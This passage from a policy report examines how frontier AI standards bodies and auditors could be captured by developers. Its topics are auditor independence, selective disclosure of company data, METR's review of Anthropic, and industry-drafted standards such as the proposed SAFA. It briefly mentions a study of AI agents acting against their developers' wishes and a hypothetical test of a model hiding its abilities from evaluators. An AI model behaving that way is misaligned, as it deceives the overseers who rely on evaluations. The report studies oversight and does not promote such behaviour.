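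The company would still choose and pay its regulator, as the plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. Competition could then reward leniency instead of better methods. Hadfield and Clark rely on government to prevent this by checking whether the regulators achieve the required outcome. That could work for fraudulent bank transactions or car accidents, which happen often enough to measure. But it would work badly for the frontier AI catastrophes that people worry about most. A careless private regulator could have a perfect record on AI-assisted bioweapons for years because no attack had happened.

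Governments would therefore have to judge how such a regulator worked as well as its results. To do that, they would need the frontier AI expertise that they hoped the regulator would provide.

### Few auditors and few clients

The people best qualified to audit a frontier developer have often worked for one, and many still own shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in the audited company from leading the audit, but would let them do limited technical work if they disclosed that stake. A complete ban might leave too few experts. Former employees who want to sell their shares can struggle to do so quickly because several frontier developers have not been listed on a stock exchange.

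An AI auditor also needs the company's permission to see training records and unreleased models, whereas a pollution auditor can measure what comes out of a chimney. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for example, drew on internal data that the company gave it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an auditor who is refused access without good reason should assume the worst and say so in the report, as financial auditors can, but this works only if the auditor can afford to lose the client.

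An AI auditor would often have too few clients to count as independent by the standards of other industries. Under those industries' rules, an auditor's independence is typically in doubt when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Even an organisation that audited all six companies in the accord would exceed both limits if it charged each the same and had no other income, because each would provide nearly 17% of its fees. With three clients, each would provide a third. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors that also do other kinds of work.

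Airline auditors have hundreds of potential clients, and a WANO reviewer is usually paid by another operator, so neither depends on the company under review as an AI auditor might. WANO reviews have a different weakness, because the people a reviewer criticises may later review that reviewer's own plant.

Assigning auditors at random would achieve less in AI than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were active in the experiment's first year. If only three organisations were qualified, a developer would know that each was likely to audit it again soon, and could try to stay on good terms with all of them. Paying auditors from a common pool would help more. Developers could contribute according to their size, and a standards body could hire the auditors, so a harsh report wouldn't cost an auditor its fee. The auditor would also need a legal right to access, or the developer could still punish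 it by showing it less.

### What private auditors can see that inspectors can't

A company may show a private auditor things it would hide from a state inspector, because the auditor can't fine it. Private auditors can work for several developers and carry good practices from one to another. They can also start quickly. The six companies in the accord have given themselves about three months to hire auditors, while Gujarat's regulator took almost three years to apply a reform it had already approved.

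Brundage and colleagues add that having governments do all the auditing would concentrate power. They also say that governments have trouble recruiting experts, though the UK's AI Security Institute is much larger than METR. Private auditors' bigger advantage is probably that they can examine more of a developer's operations. Public institutes mostly test models, and their agreements with developers may not let them interview managers or inspect security.

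As at Peach Bottom, however, a private auditor who learns of a problem early protects the public only if somebody acts on it. A standards body could require auditors to report serious dangers directly to the national regulator and let them keep less serious findings confidential. Developers might then be less open, but mainly about problems they would have most reason to hide from an inspector anyway.

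### Whether scarce expertise strengthens the channel

A shortage of auditors can help the auditors as well as the developers. In Gujarat, audit firms competed so hard on price that a plant could easily replace a strict auditor. If only a handful of organisations can audit a frontier developer, a company that dismisses its auditor has few alternatives. If six companies need an auditor by the same date, good auditors should also be in a strong position to demand access and the right to publish.

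That holds only if someone decides who is qualified. The accord calls for an "auditor or evaluator", and a company that found METR's terms too demanding could turn to a large accounting firm that knows less about AI. Accreditation would close off that option, and the scarcity of qualified auditors would then be an advantage for strict ones.

Scarce expertise helps developers more clearly at the next stage, when a government has to judge the auditors. The back-checks in Gujarat were possible because engineering colleges could measure pollution as well as the auditors could. In AI, only a few public institutes could repeat a difficult test, and hardly anyone outside the companies could check an auditor's opinion of a training run. Industry influence through audits is therefore likely to be stronger in AI than in aviation or nuclear power. The small number of frontier developers who would pay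 auditors may contribute as much to this as the shortage of experts, and training more experts wouldn't increase that number.

Back-checks by the safety institutes and common funding for audits would considerably weaken this channel of influence. Judging by Crawford and Sobel's model, developers would probably accept both measures most readily before the first audits. After 31 December, six developers will have auditors they chose themselves, and those auditors will want to keep their contracts.

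## Dependence on data that companies hold

An auditor can usually see a frontier developer's training records only if the developer allows it, and an AI standards body could easily end up in the same position. Data dependence is a standard-setter's reliance on facts that only the regulated companies hold and that it cannot readily check. Boeing's fuel-burn figures don't meet the first condition, because the airlines that fly its aircraft also know how much fuel they burn. TEPCO's data on the water stored at its wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant don't meet the second, because another laboratory can measure a sample. A developer's record of how it trained an unreleased model meets both. Hiring experts would help a standards body interpret that record but would not give it access.

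Companies can exploit a regulator's dependence on their data without lying. Forging a test report could lead to prosecution, so choosing which genuine reports to hand over is much safer. A company gains more from being selective when the regulator doesn't know which reports exist.

### When silence gives a company away

The economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that a buyer can learn everything from a seller who may stay silent but cannot lie. The same reasoning applies to a standards body that needs information from a developer.

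Suppose a developer tests how often its model refuses dangerous requests. The score can be 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90%, and each is equally likely. The developer can show the body the true score or say nothing. The body demands fewer safeguards the higher it thinks the score is, so the developer wants the body's estimate to be as high as possible. If the body knows that the developer ran the test, it can reason as follows:

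1. If developers never disclosed, the body would assume the average, 50. A developer with 70 or 90 does better by disclosing.
2. Silence then means 10, 30 or 50, which average 30. A developer with 50 therefore discloses too.
3. Silence now means 10 or 30, which average 20, so a developer with 30 discloses.
4. Only a developer with 10 has nothing to gain from disclosing, and the body treats silence as a 10.

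The body learns every score without any legal power to demand one.

In 1985, the accounting researcher Ronald Dye changed one assumption, so that investors in the model don't know whether a company's managers have any information to disclose. Suppose the standards body thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer ran the test. Out of 100 developers, 50 would have no result, and their models would score 50 on average if tested. Another ten would have scored 10, and ten more would have scored 30. If those 20 keep quiet, the body faces 70 silent developers with an average score of (50 × 50 + 10 × 10 + 10 × 30) ÷ 70, or about 41. The 20 have good reason to keep quiet because 41 is higher than their actual scores, but a developer that scored 50 still discloses.

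| Developer's result | Body's estimate if it knows the test took place | Body's estimate if it thinks the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 41 |
| 30 | 30 | 41 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |
| No test | – | 41 |

The developer with the worst model gains 31 points by staying silent. Developers that never ran the test lose nine points, because the body can't distinguish them from developers withholding a result. If the body thought there was a 90% chance that a developer had run the test, silence would be worth only about 24 points, and a developer with a score of 30 would disclose it. If the test were compulsory, Milgrom's result would hold in full.

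Drug trials show that this happens in practice. A 2008 paper by Erick Turner and colleagues compared the antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with those published in medical journals. The agency considered 38 of the 74 studies positive, and journals had published 37 of them. Of the other 36 studies, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive. Doctors who read the journals were in the position Dye describes. The agency was closer to the position Milgrom describes, because companies had to register their trials with it before using them to seek approval.

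A developer can also repeat a test and report only the best run. If a model has a one-in-five chance of passing by luck, five attempts give it a 67% chance of at least one pass. A standards body that sees the pass but not the number of attempts learns very little from it.

A third reason why silence may not look bad is that disclosure can harm a company, for instance because competitors read it too. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia, another accounting researcher, argued that some companies with fairly good news then keep quiet, so an outsider can't conclude that silence means the worst. Frontier developers can nearly always give this reason for withholding data, and it is often true.

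### The carbon dioxide standard for new aeroplanes

CAEP, ICAO's environment committee, agreed on the first carbon dioxide standard for aeroplanes in February 2016, and the ICAO Council adopted it in March 2017. According to ICAO (2017), the standard applies to new designs from 2020 and to designs already in production from 2023, and in 2028 manufacturers must stop making any that still do not meet it. CAEP's stated purpose was to cut emissions by more than the industry would have cut them without the standard.

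Setting a CO2 standard for new aircraft required a forecast of how much fuel they would burn. Manufacturers knew most about this, and their planned models were a large part of the analysis. According to Transport & Environment's *A CO2 standard for new aircraft* (2015), the analysis included safety margins because manufacturers were unsure how efficient the planned aircraft would prove at certification, and failing to certify a multi-billion-dollar programme would be ruinous. Campaigners estimated that the margins made the aircraft look about 5% less efficient than expected. The strictest option then fell outside the range the model could analyse. The campaigners also thought that the second-strictest option would have looked better than the third-strictest without the margins.

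Transport & Environment conceded that the caution was understandable, and nothing suggests that anyone falsified a number. But the committee either had no measurements to replace the estimates or didn't use them. Transport & Environment pointed out that about three-quarters of the planned aircraft were already flying or due to enter service by 2017, and asked the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to collect measured data before settling on a limit.

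People outside the committee had less data. ICSA complained in *ICAO's CO2 Standard for New Aircraft*, a paper for ICAO's 2016 Assembly, that only estimates were public. Transport & Environment helped to found ICSA, so the two are not independent sources. Even the EPA, which took part in the negotiations, relied on a commercial computer model to estimate aeroplanes' emissions, according to its *Control of Air Pollution From Airplanes and Airplane Engines*.

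Independent analysts have mostly found that the standard required little or nothing beyond what manufacturers already planned. ICSA noted that the Airbus A320neo and the Boeing 737 MAX, entering service in 2016 and 2017, already beat the limit that would apply to them in 2028. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, found that the average aircraft delivered in 2019 passed the standard by 6% (ICCT, *Fuel Burn of New Commercial Jet Aircraft*, 2025). By 2024 the average margin had grown to 8%, according to GreenAir News. ICCT therefore did not expect the standard to make manufacturers improve their aircraft further.

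The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, viewed the standard more favourably at first. In 2016, its *UN agency's new efficiency standard takes first step on aircraft carbon emissions* called the standard apparently ambitious for new types of large aircraft, though less so for those already in production. By 2020 the group was arguing against the rule that would bring the standard into American law, and it quoted the EPA's own analysis. The agency expected aeroplane models to comply by the time the limits applied and saw "no additional benefits" from them.

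ICSA accepted that the standard would prevent backsliding by a small number of inefficient derivative designs. But the average new aircraft passes the limit with 8% to spare, so the standard has not achieved CAEP's purpose.

Dependence on company data only partly explains why the standard required so little. CAEP had also decided to consider only technology that would be at "readiness level 8", roughly meaning complete and tested, by 2016. ICSA argued that manufacturers would therefore never need anything more advanced than what was flying that year. The committee's members did not need secret figures to make that decision, and it probably mattered more than the safety margins. The dependence was also temporary, because once the aircraft were in service, a research group with a commercial model could show how little the standard required, although ICAO had adopted it by then.

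### The Fukushima water review

The release of treated water from Fukushima Daiichi shows how a body can avoid depending on a company's data when it can take its own samples. TEPCO, the plant's operator, filters contaminated water, which removes most radioactive substances but not tritium, a form of hydrogen. In April 2021 Japan decided to dilute the water and discharge it into the Pacific, and asked the IAEA to review the plan against the agency's safety standards.

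Neighbouring countries had reason to distrust the operator's figures. For years TEPCO had given the impression that tritium was the only significant substance left in the water after treatment. In 2018 it admitted that more than 80% of the treated water then in its tanks still exceeded the limits for release because of other substances, and said it would treat that water again.

The IAEA checked TEPCO's measurements by having its own laboratories and laboratories in France, South Korea, Switzerland and the United States test portions of the same water. In May 2023 it reported that TEPCO had measured accurately and that no laboratory had found any additional radioactive substance at a significant level. In July it concluded that the discharge plan was consistent with its standards and that the effect on people and the environment would be negligible. The discharge began in August, and the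 agency has continued to take samples.

The comparison did not resolve every objection. The first samples came from one group of tanks at a site with more than a thousand, so they were weak evidence about water that TEPCO had yet to treat again. Testing each batch before release solves much of that problem. The IAEA also reviewed the plan Japan had chosen without judging whether storing the water for longer would have been better. China banned Japanese seafood when the discharge began, despite the laboratories' findings. Chinese scientists later joined the sampling under an arrangement with the IAEA.

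Even so, the review shows that a company does not always control the evidence about nuclear safety. TEPCO owned the water, ran the treatment plant and had done nearly all the earlier measurements, but a Swiss laboratory could check its figures by testing a few bottles of the water, without knowing how the filters worked.

### Safeguards inspections

IAEA safeguards go further because the inspected state can't decide visit by visit whether to allow a check. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state must declare all its nuclear material. Inspectors compare its records with what they count, weigh and sample, and use seals and cameras to detect movements of material between visits. They aim to detect the diversion of a fixed quantity, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly what a first bomb might require allowing for losses in manufacture.

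Independent measurement can reveal that a declaration is incomplete, as it did with North Korea's first declaration in 1992. The government said that it had separated only about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated several occasions over some years, so the declaration could not be complete. The agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites, and North Korea refused. Inspectors could not force their way in, but the Board of Governors referred the matter to the UN Security Council in 1993. The refusal looked suspicious because the agency already knew what was missing, much as in Milgrom's model.

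After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had a secret weapons programme, part of it at a site they had been visiting regularly. The discovery exposed the weakness of checking only what a state declares. In 1997 the IAEA's members agreed a model for an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, and lets them take environmental samples that can reveal undeclared work. The protocol applies only to states that accept it.

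Nuclear inspectors' powers depend on treaties between states and on a material that is hard to make but can easily be weighed. AI has no equivalent. Computing power comes closest, since training a frontier model takes many specialised chips. But counting chips would not show what a developer had used them for, just as counting reactors would not show where the plutonium went.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

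In 2026 METR, a private evaluator, spent eleven weeks examining information that normally stays inside a frontier developer to learn how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Any standards body needs to know this, because the progress it expects in the two years before its next revision might arrive in one.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They also saw forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

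METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that scores on it were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

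Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

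The company's reason is credible. A rival could save months by learning which training methods had worked, and faster progress by rivals is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. Anthropic also let METR publish its main conclusions freely. But the company could give the same reason for withholding evidence that embarrassed it, which is the problem Verrecchia identified. Milgrom's reasoning also works only if the audience knows what the silent party wants, and it isn't obvious which way Anthropic would want to mislead anyone. A company preparing to sell shares might want investors to believe that its research is accelerating and regulators to believe the opposite.

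METR did secure one useful term in advance, which let it say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the withheld evidence exists, as they do in Milgrom's model.

Private access also allowed METR to compare what Anthropic told the public with what it knew. In its public risk report of August, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading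 indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended share-sale filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

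In an earlier review, METR (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's February risk report had wrongly counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. The miscount was probably unintentional, and no outsider could have found it without access to the survey answers.

METR had generous access to Anthropic, but that access was not guaranteed. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. An IAEA inspector could have cited a treaty in response. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

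Companies don't always redact this much. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing that was important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, because knowing how an agent misbehaves is less useful to a competitor than knowing how to train a better one. If so, a standards body could expect companies to be more open about dangerous behaviour than about training methods, where it would also have the fewest experts of its own.

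### How much developers publish

Outside such special arrangements, developers have become less open. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 37 in October 2023, rose to 58 in May 2024 and fell to about 41 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

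Part of the drop from 58 to 41 comes from changes to the index, which in 2025 used different questions and a somewhat different set of companies. The drop therefore overstates how much any one developer cut back its disclosures. The gap between 95 and 14 is better evidence, because both scores come from the same questions in the same year. It shows that much of the secrecy is a choice, although IBM has less to lose by publishing its methods because it sells mostly to businesses and doesn't compete at the frontier.

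The index also scores companies on what they disclose, not on whether the disclosures are true or complete. A developer can score a point for publishing results on dangerous capabilities without saying how many other tests it ran.

### Powers to demand information

A law can require developers to provide information and access that they could otherwise withhold. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can request documents and information from a developer, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

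American aviation shows how a regulator can use such a power when it knows what data it needs. ICAO's planned public database of aeroplane emissions would contain only each aircraft's identity, maximum take-off mass and final score under the standard, and manufacturers would submit these voluntarily. According to the EPA, ICAO kept the list short partly to protect commercially sensitive information and partly to get submissions sooner. The EPA proposed requiring more data under the Clean Air Act, including annual production numbers and a measure of cabin floor area used to calculate the score. It could name these items because it knew the formula and had already found ICAO's similar database for engines unreliable in some important areas.

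The AI Office can't always be so exact. Under the AI Act, a request must specify what information the Commission requires. If the office asks a developer for the results of every cyberattack test on a certain model, the developer must include the bad ones, so for those tests the office has moved from Dye's situation to Milgrom's. But if the developer has also invented a test of whether the model hides its abilities from evaluators, and the model did badly, the office won't ask for that result if it has never heard of the test.

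A request for everything relevant to safety would in principle cover that test. But the developer would decide what was relevant, and the request would make information capture, in Wagner's sense, more likely.

A power to demand information is much more useful if the standards body first has a list of what information exists. The body could require developers to register each safety test before running it, giving the date, the model version and the danger it measures, but not the result. This would reveal few trade secrets, and the body could then demand the results of the tests that looked important. It could also see when a developer had run the same test repeatedly. Registration would miss the informal checks that engineers run all day, and a developer could avoid registering a worrying test by calling it "research". Penalties for leaving out a test would work only if somebody inside the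 company was willing to report the omission.

METR's table of redacted evidence is already a list of this kind. Mowshowitz backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should see the full report. If Congress issued a subpoena, its staff could copy the table's headings into it without understanding the company's training methods. They would need experts only once the documents arrived.

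Standing duties to report also help, because the regulator doesn't have to think of the question in time. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, and these employees can tell a regulator about a test that no official would have thought to request.

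An AI standards body modelled on ICAO would have none of these powers over companies. It would depend on members that had them and were willing to share the information they obtained. The EU can compel American developers that sell there to provide information, but the AI Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets, so the body would need a confidentiality agreement before receiving it. The United States could demand the most information from its own developers, but would also have the strongest commercial reasons not to share it. The body would probably have to accept a summary of the facts about training from one of these governments or from the developer itself, much as readers of METR's report have to trust METR.

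## Standards drafted by industry

A standards body that can't find out how developers train their models would struggle to write rules for training, so it could ask the developers to write them. In this channel of influence, an industry group writes the technical text, and a public body adopts it or refers to it.

When ICAO circulates a draft in a State letter, an association that responds has to argue for each change it wants. The group that writes the draft has an advantage, because every clause stays in unless someone objects. Suppose developers draft 300 requirements, of which 30 are too lenient, and a government has time to check only 60. If it picks them at random, it will find about six of the lenient ones and miss about 24.

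The first draft also shapes later debate. If it measures safety by how often a model refuses dangerous requests, governments will probably debate whether the pass mark should be 95% or 98%. A delegate who thinks refusals are the wrong measure would have to propose a better test and persuade the other delegates to start again.

Who controls later changes depends on how the public body cites the text. If it cites a particular edition, a new edition has no force until the body adopts it. If it cites the "latest edition", the industry group can change the rule without asking any government.

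### Collision warnings at ICAO

RTCA, an American non-profit founded in 1935, and its European counterpart EUROCAE write performance standards for aircraft equipment. Manufacturers and airlines sit on their committees, but so do regulators and public research organisations. ICAO's Assembly has told ICAO to use the work of recognised standards bodies where appropriate, provided it verifies and validates that work.

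One ICAO provision that relies on their documents covers the equipment that signals pilots to climb or descend when a collision is imminent. In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, this equipment signalled a Russian airliner to climb and a cargo aircraft to descend. The airliner's crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead. Neither aircraft's equipment reversed its advice, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

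Specialists working with Eurocontrol, an intergovernmental organisation for air traffic management, analysed the weakness and proposed a fix. Committees at RTCA and EUROCAE worked on the fix and published version 7.1 of the software in 2008 in two matching documents, DO-185B and ED-143. In 2010 ICAO amended Annex 10 to require the equipment to check whether its own aircraft is following the advice, and to stop assuming compliance if it isn't. The rule applied to new installations from 2014 and to all units from 2017.

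ICAO's requirement is a couple of sentences long. According to a note beneath it, version 7.1, as specified in DO-185B or ED-143, complies. Those documents contain the detailed logic and run to hundreds of pages. In principle a manufacturer could have met the requirement with different software, but for years only version 7.1 did.

Industry only partly drafted DO-185B. Governments kept control of the aim and the deadline, and the EU set an earlier deadline, December 2015, for aircraft already in service. Public-sector engineers also understood the software well enough to rewrite it. The FAA had paid to develop the original software, and Eurocontrol's specialists helped find and fix the flaw.

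### The nuclear industry track

National nuclear regulators also adopt industry text. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules incorporate much of ASME's pressure vessel code. ASME is an engineering society whose committees include people from manufacturers and plant operators. The commission names the editions it accepts and adds conditions where its engineers disagree with the code. Other countries use other codes, so a vessel built for one market may need new approval in another.

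In 2022 the IAEA launched the Nuclear Harmonization and Standardization Initiative, partly to make it easier to sell one small reactor design in many countries. The initiative has one track for regulators and another for industry. The industry track has four groups, which cover user requirements, engineering codes, experiments to validate safety software, and ways to prepare countries for small reactors faster. The codes group has 44 organisations from 18 member states, according to the IAEA's Fischer in *IAEA NHSI Industry Track Topical Group 2*. The World Nuclear Association is a "key partner" and leads the work on engineering standards for designing and building small reactors.

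The group mainly writes working papers, some of which advocate a position. One argues that mass-produced industrial parts are "crucial" for small reactors, and another that non-nuclear standards are important. Using such parts and standards would presumably make reactors cheaper to build.

Fischer lists no safety standard among the group's results. The group has come closest to one in its work on large components, such as pressure vessels, that take a long time to make. It sent questions to selected regulators in 2023 and issued a working paper in 2024. The industry and regulatory tracks now plan a joint technical document on the subject, due in early 2027.

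IAEA technical documents do not go through the 14 steps for a safety standard, and states have no duty to follow them. But an IAEA officer who later drafted a safety guide on these components could start from an existing text that regulators had helped write. The Safety Standards Committees could still reject that text, so this route is much weaker than the one from RTCA to Annex 10.

### From company policy to public rule

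In AI, public rules already draw on text that developers wrote for themselves. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that set capability thresholds above which a model would need stronger safeguards. The company promised to pause training if those safeguards weren't ready. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop and promote the idea, so it did not come only from industry. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies, usually called safety frameworks.

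At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks. Regulators could later expect or demand them under the EU's code of practice and SB 53, California's frontier AI law.

| Text | When a developer must stop | What it publishes | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy (2023) | When its safeguards fall behind its models | The policy, by choice | None |
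| Seoul commitments (2024) | When it can't keep risks below its thresholds | Its framework | None |
| EU code (2025) | When it finds the risks unacceptable under its own criteria | A summary, where this helps to reduce risks; the AI Office gets the full text | Fines for breaching the AI Act, though not the code itself |
| SB 53 (in force 2026) | Only if its own framework requires it | Its framework, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation |

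Enforcement became much stronger. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish, and California's attorney general can sue if they don't. But in all four texts the developer sets its own thresholds. SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The EU code keeps the duty to stop, whereas California left it to each company.

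The experts who drafted the EU code did more than copy the companies. They required every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation of people, even though OpenAI had in April 2025, three months before the code came out, removed persuasion from the main risks it tracks. But developers had privileged access to the drafting, so nobody can say how much further the experts would have gone without them. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in writing standards, along with the discretion the EU's rules give providers, could weaken the limits on AI agents.

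Anthropic supported SB 53, saying that the law would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier developers already did. The law therefore probably required Anthropic to change little. This suggests how a company can influence a rule by publishing its practices early, without lobbying for any particular clause. The overlap between the law and existing practice isn't evidence of capture, since a good practice can deserve to become law.

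### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write common standards through a body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

The model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. It is a private body that the industry funds, but brokers have to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it and approves its rules. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). SAFA, as reported, would have no supervising agency and could not force anyone to join without a law.

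The developers had wanted government oversight. In July, Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, proposed a federally supervised body in which independent experts would review models and industry would pay for the staff and computing power. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Thomas says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC.

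That attempt failed when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a fuller summary of The Information's story, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

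李 lists four tasks for SAFA:

- support independent testing of models before release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments
- certify independent auditors.

SAFA would also define which models count as frontier models and so need evaluation. Together these tasks cover much of what governments have proposed for an international body. They would also let developers decide who is qualified to audit them.

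Critics object mainly to who would control the text of the standards. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez wrote that the dispute is over who writes the guardrails and whose interests they protect, not whether they are needed. Some in the industry fear that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

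According to the latest reports, from late September, SAFA was still being planned. The working group was considering candidates to lead SAFA, including the former US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached all of them. The group had also not settled SAFA's membership, its enforcement powers or whether SAFA would run tests itself.

Washington has since encouraged self-regulation in other ways. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) describes a voluntary document from the White House and several developers as a path toward a self-regulation standard. The White House Accord's minimum internal standards are also due around the time SAFA hopes to open. If the three companies have agreed on a text by then, the administration could easily use it.

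### One voice, and the limits of antitrust law

SAFA would not end disagreement within the industry. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against such a body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), and Cohere has objected publicly. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would settle their differences before governments saw a draft. These rival experts have similar biases, so they would have little reason to correct a clause that was too lenient on all three. Meta and Cohere might object to a rule's cost or to being excluded, but perhaps not to a rule being too lenient.

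A recent lawsuit tests how far such cooperation can go. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California on behalf of other subscribers. Huamani (2026) reports their claim in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The alleged agreement took place mostly in public on 12 September, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown and the other companies' leaders expressed support. It is for the court to decide whether public statements of support count as an agreement under the law.

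The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an antitrust exemption. American law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government, even for a rule that would hurt competitors. It gives less protection to companies that use a private standards body to get the same result.

A private association writes the US National Electrical Code, which state and local governments routinely adopt as law. When the association was about to approve plastic conduit for electrical wiring, steel companies recruited 230 people to join it and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that they had only been trying to influence legislation, but the Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law still applied. The case is unusually good evidence that companies can change public rules by controlling a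 private draft.

Agreeing on how to count a model's refusals should be fairly safe for SAFA, but agreeing on when to release models would be much riskier. A safety threshold falls between the two because it can delay a release. Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

The companies are unlikely to get a broad antitrust exemption soon. Senator Josh Hawley has ruled out supporting one, and the Trump administration called their request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work. But in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Miller thinks existing law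 already leaves more room for coordination than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) discusses whether cooperation on safety fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from regulators.

Antitrust law protects competition, so it is a poor safeguard against weak standards. A lenient test that every developer can pass doesn't restrict anyone's output and gives subscribers little to sue over. The threat of a lawsuit could even push SAFA toward lenient rules, because strict ones are more likely to slow releases or exclude a competitor.

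### Whether anyone else could write the first draft

The best argument for letting industry draft standards is that otherwise they may be written badly or not at all. Thomas argues that industry can write rules faster and with more expertise than a government agency, using knowledge that only insiders have. A body that could pay its engineers around $1 million a year, the figure he suggests, could also hire people governments can't afford.

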